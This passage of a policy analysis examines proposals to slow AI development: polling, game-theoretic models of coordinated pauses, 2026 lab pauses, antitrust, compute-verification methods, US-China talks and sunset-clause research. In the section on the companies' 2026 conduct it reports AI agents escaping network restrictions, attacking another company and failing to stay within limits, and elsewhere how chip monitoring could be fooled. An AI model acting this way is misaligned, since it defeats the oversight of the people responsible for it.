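| FLI, 2025 | About 2,000 US adults | No superintelligence at least until it is safe and controllable | 64% |
| YouGov, 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% |
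| Sentience Institute, 2023 | About 1,100 US adults | Regulation that slows AI development | About 70% |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | The same people | A ban on AI smarter than humans | Just over 60% |

Most of the comparison between these surveys is unsound, although support seems to fall from 80% to 60% as the demand gets stronger. The surveys took place in different countries and at different times. Gallup's respondents chose safety rules even if that meant slower development, so some might have opposed a slowdown offered on its own. The campaign groups also chose what to ask, and people who know little about superintelligence will readily agree that a machine should be safe before anyone builds it. Differences in wording could easily shift the results by ten percentage points, while sampling error for samples of this size is only two or three.

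The Sentience Institute asked the same people both questions, which avoids some of these problems. Support fell by only roughly eight points from slowing to banning, and a majority supported each. So at least among the American public in 2023, moving from a slowdown to a ban on the most advanced systems lost far fewer supporters than it has among AI company executives. A ban would take away the business the executives are trying to build, whereas the public would give up products that don't exist yet.

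None of these polls shows whether an end date would gain support for campaigners. To find out, researchers would have to describe the same prohibition to everyone and randomly vary only how it ends. Some respondents would read that it lasts for 18 months, others that it lasts until an independent body finds the technology safe, and the rest that it has no end. Any difference in support between the groups could come only from the ending. It would also help to ask people what they expect to happen when the 18 months end, since a supporter may be counting on Congress to renew the prohibition and an opponent may fear that it will.

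## When rival companies and states would hold back together

A company that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and its lead, so some leaders of AI companies have offered to slow down if their rivals do too. These offers can lead to a joint slowdown only if each company would rather slow down with the others than race ahead alone, and believes the others will keep their word.

### Two companies deciding whether to slow down

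Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. If both slow, each gets a payoff of 4, because they have time for safety work and neither falls behind. If both race, each gets 2. A company that slows while the other races gets 0. Their best choice depends on how much a company gains by racing alone.

If racing alone pays 3, each company would rather slow as long as the other does too. But if it expects the other to race, it should race as well. This is an assurance problem, in which each party would hold back if it were confident that the others would. Let *p* be the probability that the other company slows. Slowing is at least as good as racing when

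4*p* ≥ 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

A company that was only 60% sure of its rival would race, although it would prefer that both slowed.

If racing alone yields 5, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market, the condition becomes *p* ≥ 2, which is impossible for a probability. In this prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when they could have had 4 if both had slowed. Trust doesn't help, since a company would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow.

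A penalty of 3 for racing makes slowing the best choice in both cases:

| The company's choice | Payoff if the rival slows | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 3 | 3 | 2 |
| The same, with the penalty | 0 | −1 |
| Race, when racing alone pays 5 | 5 | 2 |
| The same, with the penalty | 2 | −1 |

Penalties can work even if enforcement is imperfect. If inspectors caught only half of those who raced, the expected penalty would be 1.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company should then slow if it thought its rival was at least 50% likely to slow too. Without the penalty, the company would do better by racing, however much it trusted its rival.

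More rivals make assurance harder. Suppose a company has four rivals, and any one of them could spoil the slowdown by racing. If each is 90% likely to slow, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just short of the two-thirds the company needs.

We can't tell from companies' statements which of these situations they are in. In both, a company gains when its rival slows, so even a company that intends to race has a reason to say it would slow if others did. The conditional offers that Demis Hassabis and Amodei made in early 2026 might be sincere, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could have made the same offers.

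### When a moratorium would serve a state's own interest

People who call a moratorium unrealistic often assume that states are in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that whether they are in one depends on how bad a state thinks losing control of superintelligence would be. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

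In their model, a leading state and a lagging one each choose once between pausing and racing. The choice depends on these variables:

- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth.
- Technological uncertainty (σ) measures how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence, or whether anyone can. The greater the uncertainty, the less a lead guarantees victory.
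- The winner's advantage (*W*) runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*) falls on both states. A value of 2 means that the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- The safety level is 100% for a state that pauses and 85% for one that races, so a racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time.

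Racing improves a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on *B* = 0.15/σ. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues derive two conditions for a state to pause:

If the rival pauses: *C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × *q* − 1

If the rival races: *C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15) × (eᴮ − 1) × *q* − 1

For two equally capable states, *q* is 0.5, and the conditions give these thresholds:

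| Situation | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they put *C* below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face an assurance problem, and above 8.9 each would pause whatever the other did. When Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins", he in effect sets *W* at 1, which makes a pause harder to justify. But anyone who equates losing control with human extinction will probably put *C* far above 8.9.

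A large lead creates a different difficulty, because a leader that feels safe enough to pause may tempt the laggard to catch up. If the leader in the first row had a 95% chance of winning, it would pause whatever its rival did. But the laggard could raise its own chance from 5% to about 19% by racing while the leader paused, so it would keep racing unless it put the cost above 3.9.

The model's weakest assumption is that pausing removes all the risk. When both states pause, they still compete, and one of them still ends up with superintelligence, which it always controls. Pausing in this model is therefore closer to patient, perfectly safe development than to a moratorium. MIRI's researchers doubt that even several years of work would make superintelligence safe. If pausing cut the risk only from 15% to 10%, and racing gave the same speed advantage as before, the 1.6 in the table would rise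 to about 6.

Roussel and colleagues also leave out whether states could check on each other. They expect a pause would be harder to sustain with more states. They suggest adding a third choice, in which a state continues development but puts more effort into safety. Amodei's slowdown would be an example.

Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, and several governments have since founded safety institutes, which suggests that governments are taking the danger more seriously. But a government can fund a safety institute and still value winning the race more than it fears losing control of AI.

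### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a revised policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would do so only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If every lab adopted this rule and none had a significant lead, none would pause.

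In a passage from 4 June quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic said that a wider pause would require several well-resourced labs near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each lab would also have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic thought that a company that paused alone would mostly hand the lead to another. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* adds that the labs would need rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who oversees it.

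This describes an assurance problem almost exactly, but an offer with such a strict condition is also easy to make. Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for its share listing only the week before, and Fortune (2026) thought a coordinated pause unlikely with listings approaching at three of the main labs. Tech Trenches called Anthropic's offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. In November, though, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals. Small-scale research continued during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

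OpenAI stopped more of its work. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around network restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

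Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). ABC News reports that the company had also decided not to go public that year while it continued its safety work.

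OpenAI did all this without waiting for its rivals to promise anything. But its own agents had attacked another company, and regulators, customers and potential investors were watching. Racing had become less attractive for OpenAI in particular, as if the penalty in the example applied to only one player. Its pauses are good evidence that a lab will stop when its own systems misbehave, but much weaker evidence about whether it would stop over a danger that all labs share and none has yet experienced.

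Rivals were quicker to match commitments that required little sacrifice. Altman promised embedded evaluators within days of Amodei doing so. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident behind OpenAI's second pause, and two more models on 9 November. Google claimed in Freedom Bunker that Gemini 4 Neon, the last of its four autumn releases, ranked first on an index of coding agents. A Google employee had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

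These releases show that the rest of the field did not stop, but they aren't evidence that anyone sped up to exploit a rival's pause, because labs start training models months before releasing them. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding its Mythos model from February to June. If he is right, a four-month delay to one model is a serious but survivable setback. We can infer little from this about whether a company would accept a delay that lasted two years or threatened to bankrupt it.

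### Antitrust law and the proposed exemption

Each lab can legally decide on its own to slow down, but it lacks confidence that the others will too. An agreement is the obvious way to get that confidence, but the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that enforcers or private plaintiffs could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to limit output or slow innovation. A law that encourages joint research only partly protects such arrangements.

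Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, published by PYMNTS, reports similar doubts in Congress.

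OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He said OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, also thinks existing law allows genuine cooperation on safety.

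Amodei and Lehane may both be right, because they want to protect different things. A lab that tells another how an agent escaped its test environment is sharing technical information, and antitrust officials said in 2014 that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to be a problem. But if the two labs agree not to start training before March, they are coordinating what they produce and when. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. In December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, officials had asked for comments on a replacement but had not issued one by July 2026.

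Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrow exemption that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Bloomberg's source said in September that Congress had included the proposal in the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would make it easier to share warnings but would not cover an agreement to slow down. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

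Labs could also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan. The current head of its antitrust division, Stanley Woodward, has said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". But a favourable answer would cover only the department's own intentions. Private plaintiffs could still sue, and shareholders might complain that directors had neglected their interests.

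Congress could avoid most of this by requiring every lab to wait. A lab that obeys a legally required waiting period doesn't need to agree on anything with its competitors, and the penalty for breaking the law would give each lab the confidence it now lacks that its rivals will also wait. A broad exemption would let the labs set the terms themselves, which worries Ferguson and Gomez.

### How anyone could check

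An American regulator could verify a slowdown at home fairly easily if it had the legal power. It could demand records of companies' chip use, interview staff, protect whistleblowers and rely on embedded evaluators. Checking on a foreign government is much harder. In a June passage quoted by Quartz, Anthropic wrote that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever secretly continued during a slowdown could take the lead.

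Inspectors would first have to find the chips. MIRI's draft treaty would use supply-chain records to do this. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer this method to hunting for secret data centres. Inspectors could visit known sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, chips could report their location by answering signals from servers around the world, since the time a chip takes to answer limits how far it can be from the server. But an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

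Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing, and one method is to audit their running time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 7 million, they know that any secret training used at most 200,000. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, those hours allow about 3 × 10²³ operations. It would take four such months to exceed the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft treaty. Inspectors could check the declared work by rerunning part of it in a data centre that both sides trusted, though rival governments may struggle to agree on one.

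Inspectors could also make the chips unsuitable for training. To train a large model, thousands of chips must exchange enormous amounts of data, while a group of chips answering users' questions mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, letting 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The owner could still run existing models but could not efficiently combine many such groups to train a new one. Another option is to attach a tamper-resistant processor that monitors each chip. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips.

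Most of the methods they describe still needed years of research in 2024. But they thought governments could verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. This makes the political obstacle larger, since a government would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most sensitive buildings. If training could be spread across many small sites, the inspectors would need access to those too.

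These methods suit MIRI's limit on training runs better than Amodei's waiting period. Chips would do much the same work whether a new model was writing software for customers or improving its successor, so inspectors would need to know what people were asking the model to do. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic might manage it, but China is unlikely to give an American evaluator similar access.

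Secure hardware could help an international checkpoint show that the model a government tested was the one its developer later used. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the hardware wouldn't make the tests any better at detecting danger.

### The talks between the United States and China

In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War treaties capped missiles but left both sides able to deter an attack.

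The US and Chinese governments have started more modestly, with a dialogue on AI. They held the first one in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

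On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Comparing methods is a step towards the second kind of agreement on Amodei's list, but it would not require either government to test or delay any model.

Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each country would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. In mid-November they still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain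 Unclear* (2026). A working channel could provide a little assurance, because each side would learn whether the other reported embarrassing incidents honestly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An unwritten promise with no announced way to check it gives little assurance. The promise also concerns how armies use AI, so it wouldn't require either country to slow AI development.

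Competition continued alongside the diplomacy. On 16 November the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reports that Bessent called the American labs' "substantial lead" the country's best protection against foreign AI. An administration that sees the lead as a safety measure has little reason to give it up for a joint slowdown. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

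UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on 21 November that China and the United States had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. Three days before the planned meeting, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have announced a result from that round by the start of December.

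## Whether an end date or a condition helps a law to pass

Supporters of a law that would make every American lab wait may hope that Congress will accept a temporary restriction more readily than a permanent one. Two studies of legislation, neither about AI, together give partial support for this. In a sample of bills from one Congress, those with a time limit became law more than twice as often as the rest. But in an experiment with ordinary Americans, adding an end date did not increase support for laws overall.

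### Why lawmakers might prefer a temporary law

Members of the first US Congress argued about whether an act taxing imports should have an expiry date. Some thought the date unnecessary, because a later Congress could repeal the act. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal. James Madison, who wanted an expiry date, won the argument. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) uses such cases to show that American lawmakers have passed temporary laws since the country began.

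The same would be true of a permanent AI rule today, so a member of Congress who was unsure about it would have reason to prefer a temporary one.

A temporary rule also costs companies less than a permanent one. Suppose a rule costs a company 1 unit this year, and the company gives each later year 10% less weight than the year before. A permanent rule costs it 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 units, but a rule that really ends after three years costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the company has much less reason to fight it. People who expect to benefit from the rule lose the same share of its value and have less reason to fight for it, so an end date helps a bill pass only if it weakens the opposition more than the support.

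Gersen thinks a temporary law almost certainly takes less effort to pass the first time, but he doesn't claim it takes less effort overall, because supporters have to pass it again when it expires.

He sees a particularly good case for temporary laws when lawmakers respond to a newly recognised danger. After a vivid event, people often overestimate the chance that it will happen again, and Congress comes under pressure to act before it knows much. A temporary law lets it act at once and reconsider when people are calmer and better informed. This makes sense even if the fear isn't exaggerated, since people may have underestimated the danger before the event. A member who can't tell whether the Hugging Face incident was a fluke or a warning could vote for a two-year rule on either view.

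Dorssom (2023), in *Why do legislatures use sunset provisions*, studied the legislatures of the 13 original colonies and early states from 1757 to 1795. Legislatures used sunset clauses less as their members served longer and earned more, and as their leaders gained experience. This is consistent with the idea that lawmakers set end dates when they are unsure of their own judgement, although the American Revolution also changed much else in that period.

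An end date also changes how lawmakers deal with lobbyists. AI companies know far more about their models than Congress does and have reasons to withhold bad news. If a law is permanent, they might need to win over Congress only once. If it expires in two years, they have to return to Congress, and members can punish a company that misled them. Frank Fagan models this exchange in his thesis, *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, and finds that temporary laws can lead lobbies to reveal information that lawmakers need to decide on an extension.

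Kysar (2011) is more critical of this leverage, arguing in *Lasting Legislation* that the constant threat of expiry lets members of Congress extract more from interest groups that want a law to continue. AI companies would want a temporary limit on AI to expire, so members could seek favours from them in return for not renewing it. In both cases, lawmakers would have a reason to like temporary laws regardless of what the laws achieve.

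Temporary laws can also look cheaper in official estimates. Underhill and Ayres note in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (2022) that the 2017 tax cuts were projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years and would have cost $2.2 trillion without their sunset clauses. Kysar blames the budget rules for the spread of sunset clauses in tax law, from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s to more than a hundred about a decade later. A law slowing AI development would restrain private companies and cost the Treasury comparatively little directly, so its sponsors could hide little of its cost by making it temporary.

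Kysar recommends that Congress normally avoid temporary laws, because they also make planning difficult and don't reliably lead to better decisions. She holds this view more weakly for emergencies and experiments. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation of Timing Rules*, reply that her argument is compelling for taxes but she applies it too broadly. These scholars may disagree little about AI, since a first attempt to slow its development would be partly an emergency measure and partly an experiment.

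### What a trial is worth

Suppose a legislator thinks a rule has a 40% chance of benefiting the country by 10 units a year and a 60% chance of harming it by the same amount. A permanent version would lose an average of 2 units a year, or 20 over ten years, so the legislator should vote against it.

Now suppose Congress will try the rule for one year and keep it only if it works. The trial year is still worth −2 on average. After that there is a 40% chance of nine more years at +10, which adds 36, and a 60% chance that the rule ends. The total is +34, so the same legislator should vote for the trial. The whole gain comes from Congress being able to end the rule if it fails. Gersen compares temporary laws to staged investment in start-ups, which lets investors abandon a failing project.

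A supporter who thinks the rule has an 80% chance of working would prefer this trial as well:

| What Congress does | Value to the sceptic (40%) | Value to the supporter (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the rule permanent at once | −20 | +60 |
| Tries it for a year and keeps it only if it works | +34 | +78 |
| Tries it for a year and lets it lapse regardless | −2 | +6 |
| Tries it for a year and renews it regardless | −20 | +60 |

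A permanent rule is worth voting for only if it has at least a 50% chance of working, but a trial that reveals whether the rule works is worth voting for if that chance is above about 9%. People who disagree sharply about a rule could therefore back the same trial, each confident that the results will support their view.

But the sceptic needs to believe that a bad rule will end, while the supporter needs to believe that a good one will continue. The sceptic is better off without the trial if there is more than a 63% chance that Congress will renew the rule whatever happens. Even if Congress is certain to drop a bad rule, the supporter is better off with a permanent rule unless there is at least a 75% chance that Congress will renew one that works. Anything a sponsor does to make renewal harder will therefore please the sceptic and worry the supporter.

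Legislators can roughly guess whether a temporary law will be renewed from what would happen if it expired. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would then apply. If an AI moratorium's expiry would leave no federal safety rules, members who found that intolerable might renew it even if they disliked it. A sceptic would have more reason to trust the end date if Congress had already agreed on milder rules to replace the moratorium.

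The example also assumes that one year is enough to show whether the rule works, which is doubtful for a rule against a rare catastrophe. Suppose there is a 5% chance of catastrophe in a year without an effective rule, and a legislator gives the rule a 40% chance of preventing it entirely. If no catastrophe happens that year, the legislator should raise that 40% to only about 41%, because a catastrophe was unlikely anyway. The rule's drawbacks would be much easier to see, since companies could count the releases they had delayed.

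In a year, Congress would learn more about other questions, such as whether the labs obeyed, how much safety research they did and whether Chinese developers gained on them. These are the main doubts about a waiting period like Amodei's. A trial therefore makes more sense for a waiting period than for a ban on superintelligence, since the ban's supporters mostly want to prevent something that has never happened.

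Congress may also ignore what it learns. Gersen describes a tax credit for hiring certain workers that Congress extended despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. Companies may also behave differently when they know a rule will expire. An AI lab might wait out an 18-month limit on large training runs but redesign its research around a permanent one, so the trial would be a poor guide to the permanent rule's effects. However, Fagan (2013) argues in *After the sunset* that a temporary law may still influence how organisations behave after it expires. A lab that had built better monitoring to comply with a two-year rule might well keep using it.

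### Time-limited bills in the 110th Congress

Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, tested whether an end date makes a bill more likely to become law. They studied 1,025 randomly selected bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). About 31% had a time limit, and 13% of those became law, compared with 5% of the others.

A raw comparison like this can mislead because sponsors choose whether to include an end date. A sponsor who expects strong opposition may add one to win votes. The time-limited bills would then include many difficult cases, and the raw figures would understate how much an end date helps. The figures could also overstate the effect. Congress authorises many programmes for a few years at a time and sometimes renews them by changing little more than the date, so some time-limited bills pass easily because they are routine.

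To deal with this, Fagan and Bilgel needed something that affected whether a legislator chose an end date but had no other influence on whether the bill passed. They used the legislator's number of children. Presumably, people with more children think differently about how long a law should last. If so, comparing the bills of legislators with larger and smaller families can show how an end date affects a bill's chance of passing. They estimated two equations together, one for whether a bill had an end date and one for whether it became law, and allowed for unmeasured influences on both.

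The method works only if family size has no other effect on a bill's chances, which is hard to be sure of. The number of children a legislator has may vary with age, religion and party, and long-serving members of the majority party tend to be better able to get bills passed. If the equations don't fully account for such differences, the estimated effect of the end date could include some of the sponsor's influence.

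Fagan and Bilgel estimate that an end date has an average effect of 60% on a bill's chance of passing. This makes more sense as a relative increase, from 5% to 8% for a typical bill, than as an increase of 60 percentage points, from 5% to 65%, because only 13% of bills with an end date passed. Fagan and Bilgel also report an effect of about 20% for bills that already included an end date. This is more probably the effect of the end date those bills had, which would have raised their chances from about 11% to 13%, than the effect of adding a second one, as Underhill and Ayres interpret it.

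If these estimates are right, sponsors who leave out an end date lower their bills' chances of passing, but they may have good reason. Over ten years, a permanent law with a 5% chance of passing provides an expected 0.5 years of the policy, while a five-year law with an 8% chance provides 0.4. The five-year law provides more expected years only if the chance that Congress will renew it for another five years is above 25%. Some legislators may also value permanence for its own sake. Fagan finds in his thesis that older lawmakers in certain committees prefer permanent laws, which he attributes to a wish to leave a legacy.

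A bill to slow AI would differ from most of the 1,025 bills because it would face organised opposition from some of the richest companies in the world. The average effect across those bills may therefore be a poor guide to this one. In his thesis, Fagan describes the results as "qualified support" for his theory that temporary laws meet less opposition.

### An experiment with American adults

Underhill and Ayres could change the end date of a bill and keep everything else the same. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 US adults through an online marketplace for small tasks and showed each a description of one invented bill. Some bills aimed to reduce drug overdose deaths, and the others to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities.

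The bills took a liberal, neutral or conservative approach. On overdoses, for example, the liberal bill allowed people to use drugs in places where they could get medical help, the neutral one trained police and paramedics, and the conservative one increased the penalties for possession. The researchers also randomly varied how each bill ended:

- With no sunset clause, the description said nothing about the law expiring.
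- With a standard sunset clause, the law would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it.
- With a conditional sunset clause, the law would expire in five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked.

Participants then rated their support from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| Readers and type of bill | No sunset | Standard sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
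| Everyone, liberal bill | 4.75 | 4.49 | 4.68 |
| Everyone, neutral bill | 5.64 | 5.56 | 5.50 |
| Everyone, conservative bill | 3.54 | 3.87 | 3.92 |
| Liberals, liberal bill | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Liberals, conservative bill | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives, liberal bill | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Conservatives, conservative bill | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Neither kind of sunset had a statistically significant effect on overall support, though Underhill and Ayres had expected both to raise it. The standard sunset changed support by −0.003 points and the conditional one by +0.06. The sample was large enough to make an overall gain of more than about 0.3 points unlikely.

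Support for conservative bills did rise, largely because liberals disliked them less. Conservatives did not like liberal bills any more than before. The paper's title comes from this difference, because liberals would be "suckers" if they made concessions in exchange for an end date and got nothing similar back.

The researchers also asked whether the bill's sponsors were acting in good faith. Sunset clauses made no difference overall. Liberals thought slightly better of a conservative bill's sponsors if it had a standard sunset, and conservatives thought slightly better of a liberal bill's sponsors if it had a conditional one, but neither effect met the usual standard for statistical significance. Conservatives' better opinion of the sponsors didn't lead to support for the bill.

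A possible explanation for the worked example above is that conservatives doubted the law would really end, so the promise of an end date did little to reassure them. Among people who read a bill with a sunset clause, conservatives rated the likelihood that Congress would keep a failed law at 3.60 out of 7, compared with 2.93 for liberals. Underhill and Ayres thought of this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

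The evidence that liberals and conservatives differ is also weaker than the title suggests. Only 118 conservatives read a liberal bill with either no sunset or a standard one. Their average support was 0.18 points lower with the sunset, but with so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.95 to a rise of 0.6. That range includes the 0.55-point rise in liberals' support for conservative bills with a standard sunset. Underhill and Ayres also ran many comparisons without correcting for how many they ran, and they acknowledge that about one test in 20 would look significant by chance.

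Another possible explanation is that an end date reassures people about a burden more than about a benefit, whatever their politics. The conservative bills imposed burdens, either harsher penalties for drug possession or a requirement that people on Medicaid work or volunteer, while the liberal bills offered services or benefits. Conservatives' own support for conservative bills was somewhat higher with an end date, which fits this explanation better than a theory of compromise. A slowdown would burden AI companies, so if this explanation is right, an end date might help it pass. But this is only a guess, because no liberal bill in the experiment imposed a burden.

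### Why bills and citizens can give different answers

Both studies could be right, because an end date can win the few votes a bill needs without changing average opinion much. Suppose 57 senators support a permanent AI rule and it needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If an end date wins over five opponents and loses one supporter, the rule has 61 votes and can pass, even though average support among the 100 senators has barely changed.

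An end date can also help a bill pass without persuading anyone. No Democrat in the Senate voted for the 2017 tax cuts, but the sunset clauses held down their official cost, which let Republicans use a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. Fagan and Bilgel would have counted a law like that as one its end date helped to pass, while Underhill and Ayres would have found no effect if they had asked Democratic senators whether the end date made them like it more.

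Unlike survey respondents, legislators also have to consider that they may vote on a temporary law again, perhaps just before an election, and they negotiate over its contents as well as its length. A sponsor may add an end date instead of weakening the rest of the bill, or may do both. Fagan and Bilgel's outcome is whether the bill became law, so a weak law counts as much as a strong one. Underhill and Ayres held the contents fixed, which makes their comparison cleaner but leaves out the bargaining.

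Underhill and Ayres suggest repeating their experiment with state legislators, because Congress probably has too few members to give a reliable answer. A waiting period for new AI models would be a suitable rule to test.

### Conditions that end a rule and conditions that keep it

The conditional sunset in the experiment differs from the conditions in most proposals to slow AI. The law in the experiment would lapse unless officials certified that it worked, whereas Sanders's data centre moratorium would continue unless Congress ended it. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether a condition like the one in the moratorium wins support.

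Such a condition does little for the sceptic in the worked example, who would still value the rule at −20 if Congress stayed deadlocked for all ten years. A member might still vote for the moratorium to pressure Congress to pass a safety law, but only if that member wanted the law or at least expected to find it acceptable.

A condition could work more like a trial if officials judged whether it had been met and legislators trusted those officials. Underhill and Ayres distinguish two versions. In one, Congress must still vote to renew the law after a favourable evaluation. In the other, a favourable evaluation keeps the law in force automatically. Automatic renewal gives supporters more security, because deadlock in Congress can't then make the law lapse, but it also gives sceptics more reason to worry about who does the evaluation. In the experiment, people did not support conservative bills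 significantly more when the health department would decide than when Congress would.

The choice of evaluator would probably matter more for an AI rule, because the parties disagree about what success means. The labs might want the rule to end once they could show that their models were safe, while an opponent such as Sacks might want it to end if American labs lost ground to China. An evaluator could report on both, but Congress would have to decide in advance which finding should end the rule, and that decision could be as hard to negotiate as the rule itself.

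## What lawmakers have done with proposals to slow AI

Congress has not yet passed a law to slow AI development, so nobody can compare how temporary and permanent versions have fared. It has voted on a different kind of temporary rule, which would have limited state regulation of AI. Senators cut the proposed term from ten years to five, and the Senate then rejected the rule 99 to 1.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

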